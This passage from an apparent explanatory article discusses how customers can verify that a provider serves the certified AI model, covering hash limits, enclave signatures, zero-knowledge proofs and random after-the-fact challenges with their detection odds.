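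A hash on the certificate doesn't reveal such a change by itself. The shopper sees only the model's replies and can't calculate its hash from them, so the owner could publish the hash of one model and serve another. Scaramuzza and colleagues note the same limit in their own system, whose proofs cover the file the owner committed to but not the running service. Users can check which model answered only if something links each reply to the hash, such as the enclave's signature in the Cambridge procedure or a zero-knowledge proof.

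Proving every reply would be too slow, so South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge replies afterwards. The owner answers at normal speed, and a customer can later demand proof that the certified model produced a particular reply, chosen at random or because the customer is suspicious. If the owner secretly sends 5 per cent of requests to a cheaper model, 60 random challenges have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Rarer substitution is much harder to catch. If the owner sends only 0.1 per cent of requests to the cheaper model, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

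Somebody has to keep each challenged prompt and reply, along with the random seed. If the owner keeps them, it can't promise zero data retention, so it would be better for the customer to store them. Challenges also have to cost the customer something, or a rival could overwhelm the owner with demands for proofs. South and colleagues suggest that the loser might pay.

Until proofs become practical for large models, the retailer should rent a fixed version, require notice before the owner retires it, and store the version name that comes with each reply. It can also rerun its practice prompts regularly, since a sudden change in the results would suggest that the model has changed. The certificate should state whether users can verify which model is in service or must take the owner's word for it.
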